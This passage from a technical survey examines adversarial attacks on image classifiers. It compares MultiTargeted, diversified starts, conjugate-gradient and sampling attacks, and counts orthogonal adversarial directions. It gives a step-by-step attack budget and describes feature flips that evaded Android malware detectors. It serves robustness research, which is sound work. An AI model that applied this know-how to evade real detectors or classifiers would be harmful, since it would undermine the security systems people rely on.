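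Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage of MultiTargeted with an image that has a single pixel and three possible classes. Brightening the pixel raises the score of one wrong class, but never enough to change the label. Darkening it changes the label to the other wrong class. A margin-loss run that starts on the bright side moves to the bright end and fails. If a random start is equally likely to fall on either side, at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted aims one run at each wrong class, so one of its two runs always succeeds.

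The same problem arises with linear classifiers in general. In a million trials with random three-class classifiers, two runs of ordinary PGD fooled 96.2% of the classifiers that some allowed perturbation could fool. The rate was 92.4% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. MultiTargeted succeeds every time because each $L_t$ is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and PGD reaches the maximum of $L_t$ from any start. Gowal and colleagues prove that the same holds for any network that is linear throughout the allowed region.

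The objective also affects how much the directions overlap. The earlier example had cat, dog and bird logits of 5, 3 and −1 and orthonormal class gradients. There, the dog and bird directions have a cosine similarity of 0.50 under $L_t$ and 0.84 under hot/cold. The bird direction reaches the label "bird" at an L2 distance of 5.66 under $L_t$ and 20.4 under hot/cold. In a real network, each run recalculates its gradient at every step, so the finished examples may be more or less similar to each other than the starting directions are.

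Targeting $T$ classes with $R$ restarts per class and $K$ steps per restart takes $KRT$ gradient calculations. Each image has nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 but 999 in ImageNet, so Gowal and colleagues target only the highest-scoring wrong classes on ImageNet.

They usually run the attack with the optimiser Adam instead of the gradient sign. Adam keeps a running average of each pixel's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The first step is essentially a sign step, and later steps are smaller for pixels whose gradient keeps changing direction. Gowal and colleagues found Adam the most consistent choice, although using the gradient sign worked better on some models.

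The next table gives robust accuracy when both attacks use 1,000 steps per run and the same total number of gradient calculations. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network and L-infinity budget | Gradient calculations per image | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues, 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
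| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted is stronger on CIFAR-10 and slightly weaker on MNIST. To explain this, Gowal and colleagues collected the gradients of all the logits at 100 random points around test images and examined how many directions they spanned. The CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear near the images, as the proof requires, but the MNIST network was not, so on MNIST the number of starting points mattered more than the choice of objective.

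On three ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/255, MultiTargeted was stronger than PGD even when it used only two target classes. Under PGD, a defence with extra layers for removing noise looked more robust than one using a standard ResNet-152, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted.

These experiments measure how many images the attack succeeds on, not how varied its examples are. As with hot/cold, collecting examples with different labels means continuing each run until it reaches its target label, and some runs may never reach theirs.

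### Starting points with varied outputs

Tashiro and colleagues' method, output diversified sampling, chooses starting points by their effect on the logits. For each restart, it draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, which gives a vector $w$. Beginning at a random point in the budget, it then takes a few steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, w^\top z(x^k)\big)\right).$$

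PGD then starts from the resulting point and maximises its usual loss. Under an L2 budget, the preliminary steps follow the normalised gradient instead of its sign.

Hot/cold also takes the gradient of a weighted sum of logits, but it chooses the weights to produce an error. Here the weights are random, so the preliminary steps may raise the correct class's score. This probably explains why the first restart is sometimes weaker than an ordinary one, but the benefit comes from running several restarts.

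Two preliminary steps with $\eta = \epsilon$ are usually enough. They take about as much compute as two PGD steps, so Tashiro and colleagues run two fewer PGD steps. Using up to 16 preliminary steps, with various step sizes, changed the average robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by no more than 0.05 points.

The mean logit distance was 6.41 for these starting points and 0.38 for random ones, measured with ten starts for each of 100 images. Two ordinary PGD steps from random starts raised the distance only to 0.43, so the spread in outputs comes from the random objective rather than the extra steps. These figures describe only the starting points. After the full attack, Tashiro and colleagues show more widely spread losses for one image, but they give no cosines or label counts for the finished examples.

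Several attacks have targeted the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues with a perturbation limit of 8/255, so the number of gradient calculations they use can be compared. These counts include the preliminary steps.

| Attack | Steps × runs | Gradient calculations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 20 × 10 | 200 | 45.18% |
| PGD, run by Tashiro and colleagues | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.06% |
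| Output diversified starts, then PGD | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| Output diversified starts, then tuned PGD | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |
| PGD, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.05% |

Output diversified starts did slightly better with 400 gradient calculations than tuned PGD did with 180,000. With 3,000, they matched MultiTargeted, which used 60 times as much computation.

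The comparison with ordinary PGD at 400 calculations is less clear, because Gowal and colleagues' tuned version did better with half as many. Some of that difference may come from the margin loss, which Tashiro and colleagues used to make their attacks stronger but which can weaken PGD on networks of this kind. In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) ran 100 PGD steps on a CIFAR-10 network trained by the same group and measured 45.09% accuracy with cross-entropy and 46.27% with a margin loss. Varied starts may partly make up for an unsuitable loss.

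The gains on other models differ widely. With 20 restarts, robust accuracy fell from 90.31% to 90.21% on an MNIST network (40 steps, budget 0.3) and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network (50 steps, budget 4/255). On the six defended CIFAR-10 models, the new starts lowered it by 0.8 to 17 points more than 20 ordinary restarts did. The largest drop, from 56.5% to 39.5%, moved that model from third place to last. Tashiro and colleagues also tried the new starts with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 perturbation. On ImageNet, the new starts reduced the average L2 length of the perturbations from 1.58 to 1.32.

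### Varying the path with conjugate gradients

An attack can also explore more widely within a single run. Yamamura and colleagues adapted the conjugate gradient method, which combines each new gradient with the previous search direction. Write $g^k$ for the loss gradient at step $k$ and $s^k$ for the search direction, with $s^0 = g^0$. Then

$$s^k = g^k + \beta^k s^{k-1}, \qquad \beta^k = \frac{-\,g^k\cdot(g^{k-1}-g^k)}{s^{k-1}\cdot(g^{k-1}-g^k)},$$

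and the image moves by

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta^k\,\mathrm{sign}(s^k)\right).$$

The attack still uses a sign function, but only after combining the gradients, so their sizes can affect the result. Suppose the gradient is (4, 1) at one step and (−1, 2) at the next. The formula gives $\beta = 7/19$, about 0.37, and a new direction of (0.47, 2.37). The conjugate-gradient step therefore keeps brightening the first pixel, which a PGD step would now darken.

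The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed range, and halves when progress stalls, as in Auto-PGD. Each step needs one new gradient, and the two attacks' running times were within about 4% of each other.

Yamamura and colleagues compared the conjugate-gradient attack with Auto-PGD on 64 models trained to resist attack, using 100 steps per run and perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. When each attack was run five times, the conjugate-gradient attack had a higher success rate on 63 models. Most gains were below one percentage point, but on one CIFAR-10 model it succeeded on 55.77% of inputs, compared with 49.67% for Auto-PGD. On about three-quarters of the models, a single conjugate-gradient run did at least as well as five Auto-PGD runs.

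One measure of variety is whether the highest-scoring wrong class changes during the search. On CIFAR-10, it changed at least once for 42.5% of images with conjugate gradients and for 1.4% with Auto-PGD. These changes also seem to explain why the conjugate-gradient attack succeeded on some images where Auto-PGD failed. For 96% of those images, the two attacks finished on different wrong classes.

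The early steps matter most. On the model with the largest gain, a search that began with conjugate gradients and later switched to Auto-PGD's direction kept the full benefit, with a success rate of about 55.8%. A search that began with Auto-PGD's direction reached only 50.9% when it switched to conjugate gradients at the first halving of the step size, and 49.7% when it switched at the second.

A later version, ReACG, corrects a weakness in the update. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* reports that $\beta$ can reach about 500, which makes the new direction almost a copy of the old one. When $\beta$ is too large, ReACG recalculates it from gradients rescaled to length 1. It also changes the schedule for halving the step size. With these changes, more images had three or more different wrong classes take the lead during a run. After 100 steps,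 robust accuracy was typically 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than with the original version, but with 400 steps or more, the original was stronger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Both versions vary the path and return only the point with the highest loss. An attacker who wants several examples could save the current point whenever the predicted label changes to a wrong one. This would take no extra gradient calculations, but a path may pass near several classes and enter only one. The first run always starts at the centre of the allowed region, which makes it deterministic, so further runs need different starting points.

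### Drawing a sequence of examples in one run

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from a probability distribution. It treats the current sample as a puck sliding over a landscape, gives it a random push, follows its motion for a while, then accepts or rejects the new position as the next sample. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) adapted it to produce a sequence of adversarial examples in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*.

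Their version replaces the push with accumulated momentum, a running average of the gradients:

$$v^{t} = 0.95\,v^{t-1} + 0.05\,g^t, \qquad x_i^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_i^t + a_i^t\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i^t)\right).$$

The step size $a_i^t$ is smaller for pixels with large past gradients and never exceeds $\epsilon$. After $T$ steps, the attack compares the new position with the old one, using the sum of the loss and the size of the momentum. It always accepts the new position if this sum has risen, and sometimes accepts it if the sum has fallen. The next trajectory starts from the accepted position with zero momentum. Drawing $S$ samples takes about $ST$ gradient calculations.

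Wang and colleagues tested the attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 2/255 and 100 steps in total. The last two columns of the table separate the effect of the new step rule from the effect of taking a second sample.

| Network | PGD | PGD with momentum | One 100-step trajectory | Two 50-step trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 98.12% | 98.93% | 98.76% | 98.76% |
| VGG-16 | 80.55% | 83.64% | 86.76% | 93.29% |
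| ResNeXt-29 | 96.60% | 98.02% | 97.65% | 97.75% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.34% | 97.83% | 96.49% | 96.39% |

The second trajectory raised the success rate by 6.5 points on VGG-16 and made almost no difference on the other networks. In a targeted attack on an ImageNet network trained to resist attack, with a budget of 16/255, the method succeeded 17.3% of the time after 10 steps, compared with 5.5% for PGD. After 100 steps the rates were 35.1% and 31.0%, so the advantage was mostly that the method needed fewer steps.

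The evidence for variety is a visual comparison. Wang and colleagues made 500 examples from one photograph and plotted them with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane. Their examples looked more spread out than those from 500 PGD restarts. But t-SNE tries to preserve which points are neighbours, not how far apart they are, so the plot cannot replace a mean distance or cosine.

They also tested sequences of five examples on commercial face-recognition services and counted an attack as successful only if all five fooled the service. The attack succeeded for eight of ten face pairs on Clarifai, two on Amazon's service and one on Microsoft's. This is a demanding test of reliability, but it does not measure variety, since five near-copies of a strong example would pass.

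The algorithm may produce near-copies, so its samples are worth checking for them. Standard Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a new random momentum for every sample, which helps it leave the region it has just explored. This algorithm instead resets the momentum to zero and starts each trajectory where the last one ended, possibly close to a maximum. Only the accept-or-reject decision is random. The standard guarantee that samples follow the intended distribution does not apply to this update, so the sequence may overrepresent one region.

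### Making searches repel one another

Restarts are independent, so two runs may find the same maximum. *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016) introduced a statistical sampling method that instead updates a set of points, called particles, jointly. Each particle follows a weighted average of the group's gradients, plus a term that pushes it away from its neighbours. With a single particle and the usual kernel, the method reduces to ordinary gradient ascent.

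Zheng and colleagues brought this idea to adversarial attacks. For particles $x_1,\dots,x_M$, one version of their Distributionally Adversarial Attack uses the direction

$$u_i = \nabla L(x_i) + \frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[K_{ij}\,\nabla L(x_j) + \frac{2}{h}K_{ij}(x_i-x_j)\right], \quad K_{ij}=e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|_2^2/h}.$$

Each $\nabla L$ uses the particle's own label. The term with $x_i-x_j$ is the repulsive force, where $h$ sets its range and $c$ its strength. The attack then takes the step $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(u_i)$ and clips the result, as PGD does.

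The particles in this attack are different test images, in batches of 100 to 200. The repulsion might push a perturbed 3 away from a perturbed 8, but it does not push apart two versions of the same 3, and each image still yields one result per run. Zheng and colleagues wanted to find the most damaging change to a whole set of images, rather than several adversarial examples from one image.

By that standard, the attack did better than PGD on some datasets. With a budget of 0.3, 200 steps and 50 restarts, it reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network to 88.79%, compared with 89.49% for PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it reduced accuracy to 65.70%, compared with 68.54% for PGD, with a budget of 0.2, 100 steps and ten restarts. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a single 100-step run, accuracy was 44.98% under the attack and 45.09% under PGD, a difference of about 11 images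 in 10,000. These results don't show how much the adversarial examples found for a single input differ from one another.

A version for one input would begin with $M$ copies of the image, all with the same label and budget. The copies need different starting perturbations, because identical copies would have identical gradients and no repulsion, so they would never separate. Each step would take $M$ gradient calculations, as many as $M$ parallel restarts, plus the distances between pairs. Ten copies have only 45 pairs, so the distances would add little computation.

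The gradient-sharing term would need attention because it pushes nearby copies in the same direction. Taking the sign of each update can also confine the effect of repulsion to pixels that hardly affect the loss. If a copy's gradient is (0.5, 0.01) and the repulsion contributes (−0.05, −0.05), the sum is (0.45, −0.04). After taking signs, the repulsion reverses only the change to the second pixel, which has little effect on the loss. Repulsion could therefore produce examples that differ mainly in unimportant pixels, making the set look more varied than it is.

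Using the values of $u_i$ would let the repulsion affect the first pixel too, though only slightly. Measuring distances between logits instead of pixels would push the copies towards different outputs, which is closer to what output diversified sampling does. Both changes would need testing, because Zheng and colleagues' experiments don't include them.

### Choosing a method for a fixed number of gradients

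The table below compares the computational requirements of these methods for one image under an L-infinity budget, with $K$ steps per run. For kernel repulsion, it describes the single-input version, which is untested.

| Method | What varies | Step | Gradient calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | Start | Gradient sign | $K$ per run |
| MultiTargeted | Objective | Usually Adam | $K$ per target and restart |
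| Output diversified sampling | Start, through the logits | Gradient sign | $K+2$ per run |
| Conjugate gradients | Path | Sign of combined gradients | $K$ per run |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Path, from sample to sample | Sign of momentum, scaled per pixel | $K$ per sample |
| Kernel repulsion | Forces between copies | Sign of gradient plus repulsion | $K$ per copy |

The choice of method depends first on whether the examples should differ in their labels or their perturbations. MultiTargeted is the most direct way to get different labels. For different perturbations with any label, output diversified starts have the best evidence among methods that add little computation, though that evidence concerns starting points and success rates, not how much the final perturbations differ. Conjugate gradient is a good choice when there is time for only one run.

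The next decision is how to divide the gradient calculations between steps and runs. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with one run, then using the remaining computation for restarts. A pilot on 100 images can show when the loss stops rising. If it levels off after 40 steps, 20 runs of 50 steps will probably find more adversarial examples than two runs of 500.

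Suppose that the limit is 1,000 gradient calculations per image on a ten-class model. A reasonable first allocation is:

1. Run one conjugate-gradient attack for 100 steps and store a misclassified point for each wrong label it reaches.
2. Run 50 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes, which takes 450 calculations. Continue each run past other wrong labels until it reaches its target or runs out of steps.
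3. Use the remaining 450 on nine output diversified starts, each with two preliminary steps and 48 PGD steps.
4. Discard invalid results and near-duplicates, then count the new examples and new labels that each method added.

With 1,000 classes, the second stage can target the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. If the model is far from linear near its images, as the MNIST network was, more of the search budget should go to restarts and less to separate targets. The pilot can check for signs of this nonlinearity by testing whether logit gradients disagree at random points within the perturbation budget.

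The pilot should also include ordinary random restarts with the same number of gradient calculations. If the restarts add as many distinct examples as the more elaborate methods, the simpler attack is enough for that model. If most targeted runs end at the same few labels, the calculations reserved for unreachable classes are better used for new starts.

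## Counting independent adversarial directions around one input

Tiny variations of one adversarial example can inflate the count. A stricter count includes only perturbations that are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. Each one must also stay within the allowed size and fool the model on its own. Near-copies of one perturbation then count only once, and the total cannot exceed the number of pixel values.

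### How many directions one gradient allows

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) find such sets from a single loss gradient $g$. Their gradient-aligned method approximates the loss as linear, so a perturbation $r$ raises it by $g\cdot r$. Suppose the label changes once the loss rises by $\gamma$. The attacker then wants as many orthogonal perturbations $r_i$ as possible, each with L2 length at most $\epsilon$ and $g\cdot r_i \ge \gamma$.

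For a given $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, their lemma gives the largest number $k$ of orthogonal perturbations $r_i$, each of length at most 1, that can all satisfy $g\cdot r_i \ge \alpha\|g\|_2$. This number is $1/\alpha^2$ rounded down, or the number of dimensions $d$ if that is smaller.

The upper limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Rescale each $r_i$ to length 1 and call the result $\hat r_i$, which can only increase its dot product with $g$. The components of $g$ along $k$ orthogonal directions cannot together exceed $g$ itself, so

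$$\|g\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^k (g\cdot\hat r_i)^2 \;\ge\; k\,\alpha^2\|g\|_2^2,$$

and dividing by $\alpha^2\|g\|_2^2$ gives $k \le 1/\alpha^2$.

A rotation attains the limit. The diagonal of $k$ coordinate axes makes the same angle with each axis, and the cosine of that angle is $1/\sqrt{k}$. Rotating the axes and the diagonal together until the diagonal points along $g$ keeps the axes orthogonal and gives each one a dot product of $\|g\|_2/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient, which is at least $\alpha\|g\|_2$. With three directions, the arrangement looks like a cube balanced on one corner. The gradient points straight up, and the perturbations are the three edges that meet at the bottom corner.

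### The threshold, and an error in the printed formula

To apply the lemma, write each perturbation as $\epsilon$ times a vector of length at most 1. The requirement $g\cdot r_i \ge \gamma$ then becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}.$$

With a budget of 5, a gradient of length 2 and a required rise of 2, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the limit is 25 directions. Doubling the budget raises the limit to 100, and doubling the required rise instead lowers it to 6.

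The paper prints the reciprocal, $\epsilon\|g\|_2/\gamma$, which gives 5 in this example, outside the range that the lemma allows. The paper's summary in words has the same reversal, because it makes the number of directions grow with the required rise and shrink as the budget grows. The correct $k$ is about $(\epsilon\|g\|_2/\gamma)^2$, which shrinks as the required rise grows and grows with the budget. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, restate the result as $g\cdot r_i \ge \epsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{k}$, which agrees with the corrected formula. The slip does not affect the lemma or its proof. It should not affect the reported counts either, since the experiments tried several values of $\gamma$ and counted only perturbations that the model misclassified.

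The best single step raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. Under the corrected formula, the number of directions is the square of the ratio of this increase to the required increase. For example, if the best step raises the loss five times as much as necessary, the formula allows 25 directions.

All 25 perturbations have the same component along the gradient, equal to a fifth of their length, and they are orthogonal only because their remaining parts point slightly away from one another. If the loss is linear, those remaining parts don't change it, so the perturbations are geometrically independent but all succeed because of their shared component along the gradient. A high count is good evidence that the model is easy to fool near that image, but weaker evidence that it has many separate faults.

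### Counts on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues crafted perturbations of L2 length up to 5 on one network and tested them on a second, deeper one. They also tried two other ways of finding orthogonal perturbations. The transfer rate in the table is for a single perturbation per image.

| Networks | Search | Transfer rate | Directions on the first network | Directions that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
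| Fully connected | Second-order | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Convex optimisation | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Gradient-aligned | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | Gradient-aligned | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

These are averages, and the most vulnerable images had over 200 directions. More than half of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about 15% did between the convolutional ones. Only a small component of each orthogonal perturbation lies along the gradient, so it has less margin when the second network's boundary is somewhat further away.

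Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples fill the space between the directions or lie only along the directions themselves. They drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space the directions span. For the fully connected networks, these fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%.

The meaning of those rates depends on how the points were drawn, which the paper describes only as random. If the weights on the directions were as likely to be negative as positive, half the points would lower the loss on a linear model, and a rate of 99% would be impossible. If the weights were all positive, the differences between the directions would largely cancel. With weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mixture has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the gradient, compared with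 0.15 for each of 44 orthogonal directions. The high success rates would then mostly be evidence that the gradient direction works. The rates on the second networks, 89% and 63%, are indeed close to the 94% and 69% for the plain gradient step.

The counts also show that the linear theory is only approximate. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that the boundary of a similar fully connected network lies an average of 1.64 from the image in the gradient's direction. If the boundary were flat and at right angles to the gradient, only nine orthogonal perturbations of length 5 could cross it, since $(5/1.64)^2$ is about 9.3. Differences between the networks and between images may explain part of the gap between 9 and 44, and curved boundaries and the presence of several wrong classes could explain the rest. Clipping to the valid brightness range adds further imprecision, because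 orthogonal perturbations may not stay orthogonal after clipping.

### Searching for one direction at a time

The second-order search approximates the loss with a curved surface, using second derivatives as well as the gradient, and finds the perturbation that raises this approximation most. It then repeats the search among directions orthogonal to that perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues had to replace the network's ReLU units with smooth ones, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero wherever they exist. The second derivatives were still small, so the first perturbation pointed almost exactly along the gradient, and nothing orthogonal to it fooled the model. The search failed because the first perturbation used up the gradient, leaving no linear rise in the loss for the second. The gradient-aligned method divides the gradient equally among all its directions.

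The convex search looks only at the region around the image where a ReLU network is exactly linear. Within that region, the conditions for an adversarial example are convex constraints that a standard solver can handle. After each solution, the attacker requires all later ones to be orthogonal to it, and stops when no solution remains. This search found at least one adversarial example for 93% of the images, and 47 for the most vulnerable image. But staying inside one linear region severely limits the search. For 70% of images, none of the perturbations transferred. On the deeper fully connected network, the search found no adversarial examples for any image tested, although FGSM always succeeded.

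For inputs made of yes-or-no features, a simpler construction works. Tramèr and colleagues used DREBIN, a set of Android apps for training malware detectors, reduced to 1,000 features. They ranked the features by their influence on the model's decision, then divided the most influential ones into separate groups of at most ten. Flipping different groups gives orthogonal perturbations because no feature belongs to two groups. At least one group fooled the detector for 89% of the apps. On average, 42 groups succeeded, and 22 of those also fooled a second model. Flipping ten random features caused no extra errors. The researchers did not check whether every altered app still behaved as before, so some of these perturbations may fail the validity test.

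Searching for adversarial directions one at a time can work much better when the search does not rely on an approximation around the original image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on, up to 50 per image, for 100 CIFAR-10 test images on networks with and without adversarial training. The distance to the decision boundary rose most over the first few directions and slowly after that.

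This is a stricter form of independence than the gradient-aligned method provides. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the shortest perturbation would meet it at a right angle, and any orthogonal perturbation would run parallel to it and never cross. Finding 50 directions therefore requires curved boundaries, several wrong classes nearby, or both. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in both directions at every boundary point they examined. They also found more than one wrong class around most images. For eight of the ten original classes, the mix of wrong classes was more even after adversarial training.

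Some of the 50 directions need more than a small perturbation, however. The perturbations became visible at around the twentieth direction on the adversarially trained network, but were still hard to see at the fiftieth on the ordinary network.

Paiton and colleagues then tested the space between the directions with 100 random mixtures of them in each subspace. The boundary was usually only slightly further away along these mixtures, which they take as evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. But they could report a distance only when the boundary lay within the valid range of pixel values. In some subspaces, as few as 40% of the mixtures met this condition on the ordinary network, and as few as 60% on the adversarially trained one. The averages leave out the mixtures that never reached a boundary, which is part of the reason the images look surrounded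 by nearby boundaries.

### The L-infinity version

The rotation that attains the lemma's limit can concentrate a perturbation on a few pixels, which an L-infinity budget forbids. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues left that case open, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* solved it with regular Hadamard matrices. These are square tables of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal and all have the same sum, $\sqrt{k}$ for a table with $k$ rows. The smallest useful one is

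$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&1\\ 1&-1&1&1\\ -1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To build a perturbation, the attacker repeats one row until it covers every pixel value, multiplies it entry by entry with the gradient sign, and scales the result by $\epsilon$. With the table above, each of the four perturbations matches the gradient sign at three-quarters of the pixels and has the opposite sign at the rest. With 100 rows, each matches it at 55%. Shuffling the pixels first prevents one perturbation from getting most of the large gradient entries.

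On average, each perturbation then raises the linear estimate of the loss by

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

which is FGSM's predicted rise divided by $\sqrt{k}$. For 100 directions this is a tenth of FGSM's rise. The obvious alternative, in which each perturbation changes its own hundredth of the pixels, gives only a hundredth. No set of $k$ orthogonal sign patterns can all agree more closely with the gradient sign than the Hadamard rows do. Such tables exist only for certain sizes, and the experiments used 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100 rows.

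Tramèr and colleagues ran this search on 500 correctly classified ImageNet images, with perturbation budgets of 4, 10 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. On a standard Inception-v3, they found over 50 orthogonal adversarial directions for 30% of the images. They stopped at 100 directions per image, so the counts for the most vulnerable images may be too low. The cap applied only to the ImageNet search, so the MNIST counts could exceed 200.

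For an Inception-v3 trained on one-step attacks, about 80% of the images had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient at budgets of 10 and 16, while most of the others had 90 or more. An average over all the images would therefore not be typical of either group.

Many images with a count of zero must still have adversarial examples nearby, because at a budget of 16, a single targeted step from a random starting point gave this model an error rate of 64.8%, compared with 22.0% on clean images. The method looks only for directions that agree with the gradient at the original image, and gradient masking has probably stopped that gradient from pointing towards these examples. Another Inception-v3, trained partly on perturbations made against other models, had large adversarial regions near only a small fraction of the images. This improvement is more believable because the model also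 resisted transferred attacks better.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, used the Hadamard construction to evaluate a defence. They trained five networks together on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for similar loss gradients. This group had fewer orthogonal adversarial directions than an ordinary group of five at every budget they tested.

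The lemma suggests why. The average of five equal-length gradients keeps that length if they all point the same way, but is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$ if they are orthogonal, which cuts the L2 limit to a fifth. But a shorter average gradient does not guarantee protection. At a budget of 0.03, the defence raised accuracy from 9.0% to 35.0% against a momentum attack transferred from another group of networks. At 0.09, it raised accuracy only from 7.4% to 7.5%, even though the number of directions had fallen.

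### Why the count does not measure volume

A region that contains 25 orthogonal adversarial directions can still be a tiny fraction of all directions. Suppose that the loss is linear and that $\alpha$ is 0.2. The full-length perturbations that fool the model then form a cap around the gradient, containing every direction within about 78° of it. The number of orthogonal directions in the cap is 25 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but the cap covers less than one hundred-millionth of all directions in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image and about two parts in $10^{29}$ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

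Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose a measure that is closer to volume. They point out that a defence could remove 99% of the adversarial perturbations around every image and still have a robust accuracy of zero. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is the amount of freedom an attacker needs to find a perturbation that works, so higher sparsity means fewer adversarial perturbations. Under an L2 budget, they pick a random direction and find the smallest angle around it that contains a successful perturbation whose norm equals the budget. Under an L-infinity budget, they fix a random sign pattern and free randomly chosen pixel values until PGD succeeds. They average over 100 random choices for each image.

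If the successful sign patterns were scattered evenly, L-infinity sparsity would fall by roughly one each time their number doubled. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, sparsity was 56.8 for an undefended ResNet-18 and 277 for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model would then have about $2^{220}$ times fewer successful patterns around an image that it fails on. Real adversarial regions are clustered, so this ratio is only an indication of scale. For example, if every pattern that brightens one particular pixel succeeded, half of all patterns would be successful, but sparsity would still be fairly high because a random pattern that darkens the pixel must free it before an attack can succeed.

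Defences with the same robust accuracy can differ in sparsity. Compressing images with JPEG before classification left robust accuracy at zero but raised L-infinity sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9, so it removes some perturbations. JPEG compression brought no gain under an L2 budget. Strong models are harder to compare because Olivier and Raj measure sparsity only on images that an attack can break. One large model had a robust accuracy of 65.8% and a sparsity of 202, while the adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 47.2% and 277. The larger model is probably fully robust on the easier images, which leaves the most vulnerable ones in its average.

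On a linear loss, the L2 version and the orthogonal count contain the same information. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the angle to the nearest successful perturbation is $\arcsin\alpha$, or about $\arcsin(1/\sqrt{k})$. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the average angle was 0.180 radians for the undefended ResNet-18, which corresponds to 31 orthogonal directions, and 0.553 radians for the adversarially trained one, which corresponds to three. Measuring both quantities on the same images would show how far a network departs from this relationship, but neither group of researchers did so.

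### How many dimensions an attack needs

A related question is how much of the input space an attacker must be able to change. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, restricted PGD to randomly chosen subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For a subspace of $m$ out of $n$ dimensions, the success rate depended almost entirely on

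$$\epsilon\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1,$$

where $p$ identifies the norm and is greater than 1. Under L-infinity, $q$ is 1, so an attacker who controls a tenth of the pixel values needs ten times the budget for the same success rate. Under L2, $q$ is 2 and the attacker needs about 3.2 times the budget.

A linear model predicts this formula. A random tenth of the pixels holds about a tenth of the gradient's total absolute value, and a random subspace with a tenth of the dimensions captures about $\sqrt{0.1}$ of its L2 length. In practice, success rates fell substantially only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions. That threshold depends on the budget. SimBA, an earlier black-box attack, had a success rate of over 98% with changes to as few as 1,665 of the roughly 150,000 pixel values in an ImageNet image.

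Random subspaces are a poor choice for an attacker who knows the gradient, since one dimension is enough if it points the right way. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove lower bounds, for classifiers with two classes, on the share of images that an attacker can push across the decision boundary by moving only within a given subspace. The bounds depend on how far the images are from the boundary and how much of the gradient's length lies inside the subspace. A random $m$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional input space captures about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of that length. A subspace built from directions that gradients share across many images can capture far more with the same number of dimensions.

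Larger inputs also seem easier to attack. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found this consistently across image datasets and network designs. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

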